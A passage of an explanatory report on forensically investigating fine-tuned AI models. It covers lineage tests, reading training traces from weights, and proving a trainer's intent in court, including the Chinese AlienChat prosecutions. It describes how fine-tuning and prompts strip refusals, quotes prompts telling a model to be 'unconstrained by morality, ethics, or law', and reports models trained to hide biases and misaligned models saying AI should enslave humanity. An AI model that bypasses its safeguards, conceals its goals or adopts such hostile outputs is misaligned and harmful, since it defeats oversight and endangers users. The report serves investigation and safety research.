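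| Checkpoints | How the model developed and, from the file dates, roughly when | Who started the run; copying a file can also change its date |
| Cloud bills | Which account rented processors, for how long, and who paid | What ran on the processors, unless the provider kept logs |
| Repository history | Each edit to the code, with a name, a date and usually a comment | Who really made the edit, because users can set the name and date themselves |
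| Upload account | Who published the file, as far as the host knows, and when | Whether the uploader trained the model |

Because each record leaves something unproven, the examiner looks for places where two of them agree. She can start by computing a hash of every file, a short code that in practice only identical files share. If the last checkpoint in a training folder has the same hash as the adapter, the two files are the same. The man could have copied a downloaded file into that folder, but he would have trouble explaining nine earlier checkpoints of the same adapter, each slightly less capable than the one after it.

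She can also repeat part of the run by loading the eighth checkpoint, training it with the recorded data and settings, and comparing the result with the ninth. The two will rarely match exactly, because graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, but they should be far closer than if she had trained on different data.

If the configuration file is missing, investigators can run a rougher test on a text model using the loss *L* from the first section, which training lowers. If the model's loss on a seized dataset is much lower than the base model's, and the gap is much smaller on similar text from elsewhere, the model probably learned from that dataset or from one that overlaps with it.

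Some tools for training image adapters also write a summary of the training run into the adapter file, including the start time, the number of images and the most common captions. Anyone can edit or delete this summary, but a trainer who doesn't know about it may well leave it in.

All of this evidence links the file to a machine or an account. Linking the suspect to either one takes ordinary detective work, such as finding out who knew the password, whose card paid for the processors, who else used the laptop, and what the suspect told friends during the training run.

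### Tracing the base model

Sometimes only the weights are available, for example from an anonymous upload. The examiner first has to find the base model and compare the two to see what the fine-tuning added. Running the suspect model alone shows what it can do now, but the base model may already have been able to do the same.

Uploaders on Hugging Face can name the base model on their model's description page, but this entry is optional and nobody verifies it (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026, *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*). It can be wrong because of a mistake or because a third party re-uploaded the file. The base model is easier to identify for an adapter, because the adapter's weight matrices have to fit those of the base model and it will usually work properly only with that model or a close relative.

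An examiner who has both sets of weights can test statistically whether one complete model is related to another. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents a test of whether two models began training from separate random starting points. The test generates artificial copies of each model that would be just as likely as the original if the two were unrelated, then checks whether the real pair is more alike than the copies. Under certain assumptions about the models' design and training, this gives an exact p-value, the probability of finding at least this much similarity between unrelated models. Among 210 pairs drawn from 21 open-weight models, the test identified every related pair, and it remained effective after long fine-tuning. For a model that somebody has restructured, perhaps to hide its origin, the paper proposes a different test, which matches the two models' internal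 activity.

Several teams have also devised "fingerprints" that an examiner can compute from weights alone. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, measure the overall size of the weights in each layer and compare two models by correlating these layer-by-layer profiles. On more than 110 pairs of models, their fingerprint and three earlier ones all gave high scores to pairs with a shared base, the relationship that matters in a fine-tuning case. The earlier fingerprints were much poorer at telling unrelated models from different-sized models in the same series, and one did worse than chance. An expert should therefore check that researchers have tested a fingerprint on the question the court is asking.

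If the model is behind a website, the examiner may see only its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that needs only these, because a fine-tuned model's outputs usually stay close to its parent's. Across more than 600 models from Hugging Face, 90–95% of the parent links the test reported were real, and it found 80–90% of those that existed. Such a result might justify a demand for the weights, but with up to one reported link in ten wrong, it would not be enough on its own for a criminal case. A newer test of this kind, *Stemma* (2026), assumes that nobody has adapted the model or the website to defeat it, which a defendant with something to hide may have done.

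Similarity between two models does not show which came first. This matters if two people have closely related models and each says the other did the training. Ogawa and colleagues' method can suggest an order. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model assigns to its training examples, and models derived from that model inherit much of the increase. The researchers measured these increases for each training task and used them to reconstruct 25 family trees of models. They identified the right parent 74% of the time when they had the actual training examples, compared with about 17% for guessing in a tree of seven models.

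The method still gets one parent in four wrong, even though it assumes that the examiner has every model in the family and knows every task that any trainer might have used. The training examples may be even harder to get. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) criticizes an earlier lineage method for needing the fine-tuning data, because malicious publishers are unlikely to disclose it.

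Ogawa and colleagues also exclude merged models, which people make by combining the weights of two or more models. The original models may have had different trainers, and the person who merged them may never have trained a model.

### Comparing the model with its base

Once the examiner has the base, she can subtract its weights from those of the fine-tuned model:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

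*PHLoRA* (2025) shows how to compress this difference into the two thin grids of an adapter, *B* and *A*, without training data. If the trainer used LoRA and then folded the adapter into the model, grids of the original width should reproduce the difference almost exactly. An examiner who finds a configuration file with *r* = 16 on the laptop can check whether grids of width 16 do so.

The difference is still only a mass of numbers, and nobody can read the subject of the training from it directly. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found the subject in the models' activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes text. Their method has five steps:

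1. Run 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through both the base and the fine-tuned model.
2. At the middle layer, for each of the first five words or word fragments, subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's.
3. Average the differences across all the samples. Effects peculiar to one sample mostly cancel out, leaving whatever the fine-tuning changed everywhere.
4. Convert the average into the words it most resembles.
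5. Add a magnified copy of the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated requests, and read the answers.

One of the test models was trained on risky financial advice. When the magnified difference was added, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a pitch for high-growth stocks.

The researchers used 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, built on seven base models of 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Most had been trained on false facts, bad advice or a word-guessing game. An AI agent based on GPT-5 received the results of the comparison, asked each pair of models up to five questions, and described what it thought the training was for. A second AI model graded the description against the truth. The agent identified the broad aim for 91% of the models. An agent that could only question the models identified it for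 39%, even with 50 questions. Details were harder to recover, and the agent with the comparison results earned one of the top two grades for only 30% of the models.

The method is promising because many fine-tunes toward a prohibited capability are probably narrow in the same way, but it depends heavily on that narrowness. When the researchers mixed the training text with an equal amount of ordinary text, the agent's average grade never rose above the mark for naming the broad subject. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chatbot left few traces or none. A blank result therefore does not rule out targeted training. Trainers may mix their data for innocent reasons, such as preserving a model's general abilities. The narrow training also came last in the test models, so it is unclear how well the traces would survive long further training on something else.

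Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, got better results on mixed data by comparing the models' outputs. Before choosing a word, a language model gives every possible next word a score. For a word *v* after a text *x*, they compute

$$\Delta_v(x) = s_{\text{fine-tuned}}(v \mid x) - s_{\text{base}}(v \mid x)$$

where *s* is the score. They suggest taking 1,000 samples of ordinary text and 30 positions in each, listing the 100 words whose scores rose most at each position, and counting how often each word makes the list. After training on cake recipes, "cake" tends to score higher even in text about something else. This method outperformed Minder and colleagues' at every mixture tested, up to twice as much ordinary text as training text.

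A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to have 52 biases and then trained again to conceal them. The method found words related to at least a third of the biases. Which ones it found depended partly on the sample text. Spanish text, for example, revealed a bias about Spanish answers. An examiner should therefore report every text she tried, including those that revealed nothing.

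Kocher and colleagues grouped words whose scores rose together, which separated the two subjects a model had been trained on, cake baking and code comments. Another group consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings in the training documents. A quirk like that could be more useful to an investigator than the subject, because many people might train a model on malware but few would have a dataset with the same odd headings.

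Other methods break activations down into thousands of recurring patterns, called features, and look for those that appear only in the fine-tuned model. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, used such a method to isolate the features that caused the new behavior in 10 narrowly fine-tuned models of 1 billion to 9 billion parameters. These results need checking because the analysis can itself create differences. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an artificial test with known answers, in which an apparent difference between two models disappeared once the analysis could use far more features than really existed. It can also be hard to tell whether a feature comes from the fine-tuning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a check for this, but it requires the fine-tuning data, which an investigator with only the weights does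 not have.

### Recovering the training data

*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents SELECT, a method intended to approximate a model's fine-tuning data from its weights. SELECT estimates the direction in which training on each document in a large public collection would move the base model's weights. It then picks documents one at a time so that their combined effect would move the weights toward those of the fine-tuned model. The method needs the base model's weights, and the paper assumes that some details of the training procedure are also known.

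To judge the chosen documents, the researchers trained a fresh model on them. They first trained GPT-2, a small older model, to sort news stories into four topics. A thousand documents chosen by SELECT gave 80% accuracy, compared with about 65% for random documents and 88% for the real training data. SELECT did less well on sorting factual articles into 14 classes (60%, against 40% for random documents and 88% for the real data) and on telling positive film reviews from negative ones (64%, against 55% and 81%). With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on web text, SELECT reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 3.3 to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for the real data.

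These documents are good substitutes for the training data, but not the data itself. In the Llama test, the chosen documents were hardly more similar to the real ones than random documents were, perhaps because the whole collection already resembled the training data. An expert could tell a court that the trainer probably used something *like* these documents, but not that the trainer had any particular one. The results improved as the real training data made up more of the collection, so investigators should add any dataset they have seized to it.

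Most of this research concerns language models, but the Manchester adapter is for images. In *W2T* (2026), researchers trained adapters on pictures that shared certain traits, such as facial features or bird markings, and predicted those traits from the adapters' weights alone, with some success. Such methods could be especially useful for suspected child abuse image models, because an examiner who runs one to test it may create more abuse images.

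Even a perfect reconstruction would show only the subject matter, not the motive, as with the forum moderator and the harasser in the first section.

### Putting the analysis before a court

In US federal courts, *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party calling an expert to show the judge that the testimony more likely than not will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and reflects reliable methods reliably applied. Judges often assess reliability with the factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) lists as testability, peer review, a known or potential error rate, controlling standards and general acceptance. Some US states use the older *Frye* test, which looks mainly at general acceptance, and civil-law countries have their own rules. Under the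 Criminal Practice Directions, judges in England and Wales should also consider the validity of an expert's methods and the margin of uncertainty in the results.

Model comparison is easy to test, since anyone can train a model on known data and see whether a method identifies the subject of that data. Some of the work has also appeared at peer-reviewed conferences. The error rate is a bigger problem, as it is for the watermarks that *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* examines. A court needs to know how often the method would report a harmful aim for a model trained without one. Minder and colleagues' 91% does not measure this, because all the models they tested were trained with a narrow aim.

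*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) provides a more useful figure. The owner of some text plants statistical marks in it, and a test later checks a model for signs of them. With the false-positive rate set at 1%, the test detected 73.4% of 7-billion-parameter models for which marked text made up a tenth of the training data. A positive result is therefore about 73 times as likely from such a model as from a clean one. The odds of guilt also depend on how many of the tested models are clean. If police tested 5,000 models and only one had learned from the marked text, they should expect about 50 false alarms. The method works only for text that somebody marked in advance.

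If an examiner's method has no published error rate, she can measure one. She might train 50 adapters from the same base model on lawful neighboring subjects, such as defensive security notes in a malware case, and mix them with the suspect adapter. A colleague who doesn't know which is which then analyzes them all. If he flags none of the 50, the true false-positive rate is probably below about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That is modest assurance for a criminal trial, but the test uses the same base model as the suspect adapter and measures how often the method mistakes lawful training for prohibited training.

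Some of these methods also use AI systems to interpret or grade the results. The US judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) thinks Rule 702 already applies when a testifying expert relies on AI. It drafted Rule 707 for AI output offered without an expert, but decided in May 2026 not to advance it yet. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are now moving toward shelving the project.

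The draft's explanatory note is still a useful guide to what an opponent will ask. It lists questions for judges to consider, such as whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances, what records the system keeps or deletes, and whether someone else can reproduce or audit the output. An expert who used a commercial AI model may be unable to repeat her analysis after the company retires it. She can avoid this by using an open-weight model and saving a copy of it with her settings, prompts and results.

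## Proving purpose from the training record

Once investigators have tied a training run to one person, they still have to prove what he was trying to achieve. Few trainers write down their purpose, so courts usually infer it from conduct. They may not make that inference automatically. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a judge can't tell jurors to presume that people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. Section 8 of the UK's Criminal Justice Act 1967 likewise lets jurors in England decide whether to draw that inference after considering all the evidence.

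A court can infer a lot about a trainer's purpose from how they trained the model, because they had to make a series of choices and often left a record of the alternatives. A choice is evidence of a prohibited purpose if someone with an innocent aim would probably have chosen differently.

Suppose police in Leeds arrest a man who has fine-tuned an open-weight text model, which now writes convincing messages that appear to come from banks and ask customers for their passcodes. The prosecutor charges him under section 7 of the Fraud Act 2006 with making an article, which can be a program or electronic data, intending it to be used for fraud. The man says he was building a tool to write payment reminders for small lenders. For each choice in the training record, the prosecutor has to ask what someone building a payment-reminder tool would have done.

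### The evidence, from hardest to easiest to explain

Six kinds of evidence are likely to matter. A statement of aim is usually the hardest to explain innocently, and a provocative product name is usually the easiest, though the details of a case can change the order.

A statement of aim can reveal the intended use as well as the capability, which hardly anything else in the training record does. It is stronger evidence if the trainer wrote it to get something done, because it is then much less likely to be a joke, a boast, or a description of a fault the trainer wanted to fix. "It keeps asking people for their passcodes" could be a complaint about the model. But if the trainer paid a freelancer before the run to write 200 messages that would make pensioners give up their codes, that request is hard to explain as a joke. Many trainers now have AI agents write and run the training code, so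 an examiner should also look for the instructions they typed to the agent.

In reinforcement learning, somebody has to define success. Suppose the reward for a message *y* is

$$R(y) = q(y) + \lambda\, s(y)$$

where *q* is a score for clear writing, *s* is a score for how likely the message is to extract a passcode, and *λ* is a number the trainer sets. If *λ* is positive, training favors messages that extract passcodes, and a person building a reminder tool has no reason to want that. The man's best answer is that *λ* was negative, because the same scorer then teaches the model to *avoid* such messages. If *λ* is zero, the software merely records *s*. The scorer's name and code are identical in all three cases, so the examiner has to find the value that applied during the run. He could also say that he got the sign wrong, but someone who did that would normally notice the results and stop.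 A vaguer reward is easier to explain. Lenders want people to answer their reminders, so points for getting any reply would fit his story.

The choice of examples can be almost as telling. The man took 900 messages from a public archive of 60,000. Scams make up 3% of the archive and 95% of his selection. He says he picked short, polite messages about payments. The examiner can apply that rule to the archive herself, and if only 6% of the messages it picks out are scams, the rule does not explain his dataset. Examples that he wrote himself would be harder still to explain. His best answer is that he downloaded the selection ready-made and never looked at it closely, so the choices were someone else's. (A person building a scam filter would also collect scams, but that is not his story.)

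He also trained 11 versions of the model and kept one. Keeping the version with the highest scam score proves little by itself, since a model that writes better will usually write better scams too. The examiner should look for versions where the writing and scam scores diverge. Suppose version 7 scored 88 for clear writing and 41 for extracting passcodes, version 11 scored 79 and 66, and he kept version 11. He gave up some clarity for a more effective scam, a trade no lender would have asked for. He might reply that he never read the scores and that the software chose the version automatically, using a measure that came with code he had copied.

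Removing refusals is much weaker evidence. Developers usually train chat models to refuse some requests, and people who fine-tune the models often train the refusals away. Many do it because the model also refuses ordinary questions from novelists, nurses and historians. The man could say he did it because the model would not write a firm letter about a debt. Removing refusals tends to affect many subjects at once, so it is little evidence of his interest in any one of them. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals by accident. The evidence is stronger if he removed only the refusals to impersonate a bank.

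Names, tags and advertising are the easiest evidence to explain away because people exaggerate to get attention. The man may have chosen a criminal-sounding name for a laugh, or somebody else may have re-uploaded the file with a new description. If he wrote the sales page after training, it is better evidence of why he released the model than of why he made it. Prices can be stronger evidence. If he charged £20 for a version that writes reminders and £400 for one that asks for passcodes, he knew which his customers valued more, and he can't easily call the second a by-product of the first.

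### AlienChat

Two Chinese prosecutions show how courts infer purpose from choices like these, although the defendants in both changed a model's instructions, not its weights.

AlienChat was a companion app that offered young people intimacy and emotional support. Its developers connected it to foreign large language models and launched it on app platforms in June 2023. Users reported it to the authorities, and police arrested the two people behind it in April 2024. *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* (Cao, 2026) reports that by then the app had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying, and had collected more than 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000) in membership fees. In September 2025, the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai convicted both defendants of producing obscene material for profit. It sentenced one defendant to four years in prison and the other to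 18 months.

The main evidence of intent was the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of every conversation. Zhang (2026), in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*, quotes two of the phrases the court relied on: "explicit sexual content is allowed" and "can be unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law". The court also cited evidence that the model would not have kept producing obscene content without the defendants' repeated changes to the prompts. Cao reported that investigators concluded the defendants had made these changes to make sexual conversation smoother, not to improve performance. The app's review mechanism checked only the characters' background stories, not what users and the model wrote to each other.

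Police appraisers examined 12,495 chats from 150 randomly chosen paying users. They classed 3,618 of the chats (29%) as obscene, and 141 of the users (94%) had taken part in at least one of these, according to the Yangtse Evening Post (扬子晚报) report *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026). The sample is good evidence of what the app did for paying users, who may have wanted sexual chat more than other users did. It is only indirect evidence of purpose, because the users helped to steer the chats. It would have been stronger evidence of purpose if the prosecution had shown that the defendants saw similar figures and kept adjusting the prompts in the same direction.

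The defendants said they had edited the prompts to make conversations livelier and more emotional. One of their lawyers, Zhou Xiaoyang, argued that the foreign models were already prone to sexual replies and that users had led the chats that way. He also confirmed that his client's prompt included the words "dark topics and explicit sexual content are expected", according to the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*.

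A developer who allows explicit content to make a companion app livelier still intends the explicit content, as a means to that harmless end. The liveliness argument would work if the sexual content were a side effect of edits about something else, but that is hard to believe when the developer wrote "explicit sexual content" into the prompt. The wording also matters, because telling the model that such content is "allowed" only lifts a restriction, much as removing refusals does, while telling it that the content is "expected" comes close to asking for it.

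The argument about the foreign models is better. If they readily produced sexual replies before anyone edited the prompts, the edits changed little. Zhou asked for an experiment to check whether identical prompts would *necessarily* lead to obscene output. That test is too strict, because a language model can respond differently each time to the same prompt. A more useful experiment would replay the same user messages with the full prompt, with the disputed lines deleted, and with no prompt, then compare how often the replies were obscene. If deleting the lines cut the obscene share from 29% to 25%, the lines had little effect, whereas a fall to 2% would support the court's finding. Even then, the experiment would mostly test causation rather than purpose, because a developer who writes an instruction has shown what he wanted even if it turns out to have no effect.

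The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court heard the appeal on January 14, 2026, adjourned to consider expert evidence on the technology, and held a second hearing on May 21. It gave judgment on December 3. 刘 (2026) reported for Beijing News, in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, that the court left the sentences unchanged but altered the offense to producing *and disseminating* obscene material for profit. The prosecutors had originally charged only dissemination, which the trial court replaced with production. Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, had objected that developers only provide a tool and at most help the users, whom nobody had charged. The appeal court evidently did not accept that, since it kept production in the verdict. But 刘's report doesn't give the court's reasons, so it would be unwise to cite the appeal as settling how much the prompts contributed.

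Some of this reasoning also applies to fine-tuning. If successive datasets or rewards each produce more of the same forbidden output, they are evidence of purpose, just as successive prompts are. A court can also compare a model's behavior with and without an adapter, as it can with and without a prompt. Trainers often have a larger model write their training examples, so they may have given that model a prompt very like AlienChat's.

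A fine-tuning case is harder to prove for two reasons. The judges in Shanghai could read the AlienChat defendants' instructions in ordinary language, but a fine-tuner's instructions may exist only as examples and scores, which an expert has to interpret. The AlienChat defendants also ran the service and could have changed the prompt at any time. Someone who uploads an adapter and has no further involvement lacks that control, and so leaves no record of seeing the results and continuing.

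### Six convictions in Zhejiang

Chinese media reported a second case in September 2026. A court in Yuyao, in Zhejiang province, convicted six people of producing obscene material for profit. The lead defendant, whom the reports call Zheng, had been a leading AI programmer at a large game company. In July 2024, he came across a foreign sexual chatbot and decided to make a similar one for money, according to Legal Daily's (法治日报) *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026). His team rewrote system prompts to get past the base model's restrictions. It also set up character cards, which are ready-made roles that steer a conversation, and added image generation.

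The service opened on an overseas platform in January 2025. It produced more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 animated ones before police arrested the team that September. Appraisers examined a random sample of 12,500 stills and all the animated images. They classed more than 9,000 of the sampled stills (at least 72%) and more than 5,000 of the animated images as obscene.

The evidence of purpose looks stronger here than in AlienChat. Zheng modelled the business on a pornographic product, so he had no equivalent of the companionship story. The pricing was also more specific, because his customers spent points on each image, while AlienChat's members paid for conversation of any kind. The income was only about $24,000 in all, which 中华网's *前大厂员工开发色情AI被判刑 技术滥用的代价* (2026) works out at less than half a yuan per image. The low price doesn't weaken the inference, because it still shows what the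 team was selling.

The defendants said that users had chosen the characters and typed the instructions. The court replied that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, so the defendants had real control over the output. The sentences ranged from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none of the six appealed. The judge said the defendants had "trained" a general-purpose model into a tool for crime, but the techniques that 法治日报 describes are prompts, character cards and the image feature, none of which changed the model's weights.

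Both courts had to find that the defendants aimed to make a profit, which their fees showed. But the law prohibited the output itself, so neither court had to find that anyone meant to use it to harm someone. In the Leeds case, evidence like this would show that the man wanted a model that writes bank scams, but the prosecutor must also prove that he intended somebody to use it for fraud.

### Combining the evidence

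Suppose she has no statement of aim, but does have the 95% scam dataset, the choice of version 11 and a sales page that hints at passcodes. Each item points toward fraud and none is conclusive. Statisticians measure the strength of such an item, *E*, with a likelihood ratio:

$$LR = \frac{P(E \mid \text{he intended fraud})}{P(E \mid \text{he did not})}$$

All the numbers that follow are invented. If half of trainers who intended fraud would have picked examples as he did, and a tenth of other trainers would have, the dataset's ratio is 5. Let the choice of version have a ratio of 4 and the sales page a ratio of 3. The calculation also needs prior odds, which are the odds of fraud before anyone considers these three items. Let them be 1 to 20, so that for each person in his position who intends fraud, 20 do not. Multiplying gives

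$$\frac{1}{20} \times 5 \times 4 \times 3 = \frac{60}{20} = 3$$

That is odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%.

Multiplying the items' separate ratios is valid only if the items are independent, meaning that, for a trainer with a given aim, one item does not make another more likely. These items overlap. A model trained mostly on scams will tend to score well on scams, so the choice of version 11 partly repeats the evidence from the dataset. The man may also have written the sales page from the test scores. If the choice of version has a ratio of only 3 once the dataset is known, and the sales page has a ratio of only 1.6 once both are known, the joint ratio is 5 × 3 × 1.6 = 24. The odds fall to 24 to 20, a probability of about 55%. On those figures, a civil claimant who had to prove the man's intent would barely win, and a prosecutor would lose on either calculation.

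Courts do not convict on calculations like this. In *People v. Collins* (1968), a California prosecutor multiplied guessed probabilities for features of a couple whom witnesses had connected with a robbery, and told the jury that the chance of another couple matching was 1 in 12 million. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction because the prosecutor had no evidence for the probabilities and no proof that the features were independent. For example, he counted a beard and a mustache separately, although men with beards often have mustaches. In *R v Adams* (1996), England's Court of Appeal criticized an attempt to teach jurors to use a formula of this kind to combine ordinary evidence.

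The Leeds figures have the same faults. Nobody has counted how often honest trainers make these choices, and the prior odds are a guess that strongly affects the answer. With prior odds of 1 to 100, the same three items, treated as independent, give a probability of 37.5%. The prior odds also raise an objection of principle, because they describe what other people do, and a court is supposed to convict a person for what he did and intended himself.

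Even so, the exercise is useful to anyone preparing a case. It draws attention to the bottom of the fraction, which is how often honest trainers do the same thing, and which prosecutors can easily forget. If 80% of fraudsters remove refusals and 60% of honest trainers do too, the ratio is only about 1.3, even if the removal sounds sinister in court. The exercise also shows why another item from the same test scores adds little, while the message to a freelancer could add a great deal.

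Evidence can also have a ratio below 1, and an investigator should look just as hard for it. Suppose the man had signed contracts with three lenders before he began training, and honest trainers are six times as likely as fraudsters to have done that. The 24 to 20 odds of fraud would drop to 4 to 20, and the probability from 55% to about 17%.

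## Ruling out accidental harm

A man in Cardiff fine-tunes an open-weight chat model on 5,000 programming exercises and puts it online as a coding tutor. The base model refused almost every request for malware, but the tutor writes it for anyone who asks. A prosecutor who charges him with making a tool for computer misuse has to prove that he intended somebody to use it that way. The tutor's malware would be weaker evidence of that intent than jurors might think. Its weight depends on how often people with an innocent aim end up with a model like this, and experiments suggest that this can happen easily.

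### How harmless data weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on public datasets that people use to make models more helpful. Before and after training, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). For comparison, the researchers also trained both models on 100 openly harmful examples. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5. The starting rates differ because the researchers used different standing instructions with each dataset.

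| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about pictures) | Not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |

Harmless data did much less damage than openly harmful data, but it did some damage every time. Both models became especially compliant with requests involving malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, so the Cardiff man's tutor could have started writing malware even if his exercises had nothing to do with it. Larger adjustments to the weights at each step and smaller batches of examples generally made the damage worse. A trainer who copies such settings from a tutorial may be careless without intending harm.

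Later work found the same problem in other models and with even less data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama 2 and Mistral models became less safe after training on school mathematics, on sorting text by sentiment, and on code. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes models that complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard test, but with more than half after training on 100 harmless examples. This happened even when the researchers picked the examples that conflicted least with the models' safety training.

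Training examples that make a model less safe are hard to spot by reading them. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) calculated how each of 939,343 examples in a public dataset would change a model's weights, then removed the 20% that pushed the weights most strongly toward unsafe answers. Training on the remainder cut the success rate of a standard automated attack by up to 22%. The removed examples included records of software tools failing and arithmetic word problems.

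The same research shows that it is risky to clear a trainer because his data looks clean. Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations with no harmful content, designed to weaken refusals. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor GPT-4 flagged them, but after training on them GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the worst kind of answer to 87.3% of the harmful instructions, up from 0%. Reddy and colleagues also cite an experiment in which other researchers trained a model on 100 harmless examples selected for their effect on safety. Attacks on that model succeeded over 70% of the time, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples. Somebody who selects data this way has to score and rank it first, so an investigator should look for the scoring and ranking code.

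### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also make a model answer questions unrelated to its training in harmful ways the user did not request. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users in these examples had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. The researchers then asked the model unrelated questions and counted the misaligned answers, roughly those that showed malice toward people or encouraged harmful acts.

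They published a version in *Nature* in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's summary, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity, to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions. The original model gave none. The 20% figure needs care because the researchers chose those eight questions for their interesting results. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

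Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset caused broad misalignment.

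In the classroom control, the model learned to give exactly the same answers as in the main experiment, so the difference must have come from the requests. Training raises the probability of an answer given the text before it. Hiding a flaw in code when a user asked for ordinary code fits an assistant that wants to harm people, but the same answer fits a helpful assistant if a teacher asked for a flawed example. Betley and colleagues proposed this explanation, and Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found some support for it inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). One pattern of activations, which they linked to toxic characters in fiction and online text, was more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

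An investigator therefore needs the requests as well as the answers. If she recovers only the insecure code, she cannot tell whether it came from the classroom dataset or the other one. But a request that mentions a class does not establish what the trainer wanted, since anyone can add that sentence to a dataset.

Malicious wording in training data can mislead a prosecutor about intent. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) began every training example with an instruction telling the model that it was a "malicious, evil assistant". The model still learned to write insecure code, but it gave far fewer misaligned answers elsewhere, apparently because the instruction already accounted for the bad behavior. A prosecutor who presented that instruction to a jury as a confession would be treating a safety measure as evidence of guilt. Someone with a harmful aim could similarly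 put an innocent explanation in the data, which could make the model look well behaved in general while leaving it with the narrow harmful skill.

The classroom requests did not make the model entirely safe either. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated that control with GPT-4.1, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but the rate rose to 7.1% when they worded the questions to resemble the classroom requests. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero either way. GPT-4o reached only 0.3% with the classroom wording, so the effect depends on the model. An examiner should test a suspect model with both ordinary questions and questions that resemble its training data.

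Training on harmless data can cause emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues found it after training on unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, but not after training on popular tastes. Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment and some incoherence after briefly training GPT-4o on harmless human-written text.

Two studies would weaken any argument by the Cardiff man that he repeated Betley's experiment by accident because beginners' code is full of security flaws. Wang and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the code had to be insecure before GPT-4o showed even mild misalignment, although with health advice, it was enough for a quarter to be bad. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, twice each. Only two became misaligned both times, and each had more than 200 billion parameters, far more than most hobbyists can train.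 All 12 did so after training on reckless medical advice, which is much closer to the harmful behavior that the tests measured.

Two other studies also found that the effect varies widely. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open-weight models and finds that their susceptibility spans almost the full range of its measure, with one misalignment rate rising only from 13.5% to 13.7%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) attributes an apparent cure for misalignment largely to the length of the training answers. A defense expert should therefore show that the effect occurs with this base model and this kind of data. Even then, occasional malicious remarks would not explain a tutor that reliably writes malware; the loss of refusals explains that better.

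### Traits hidden in unrelated data

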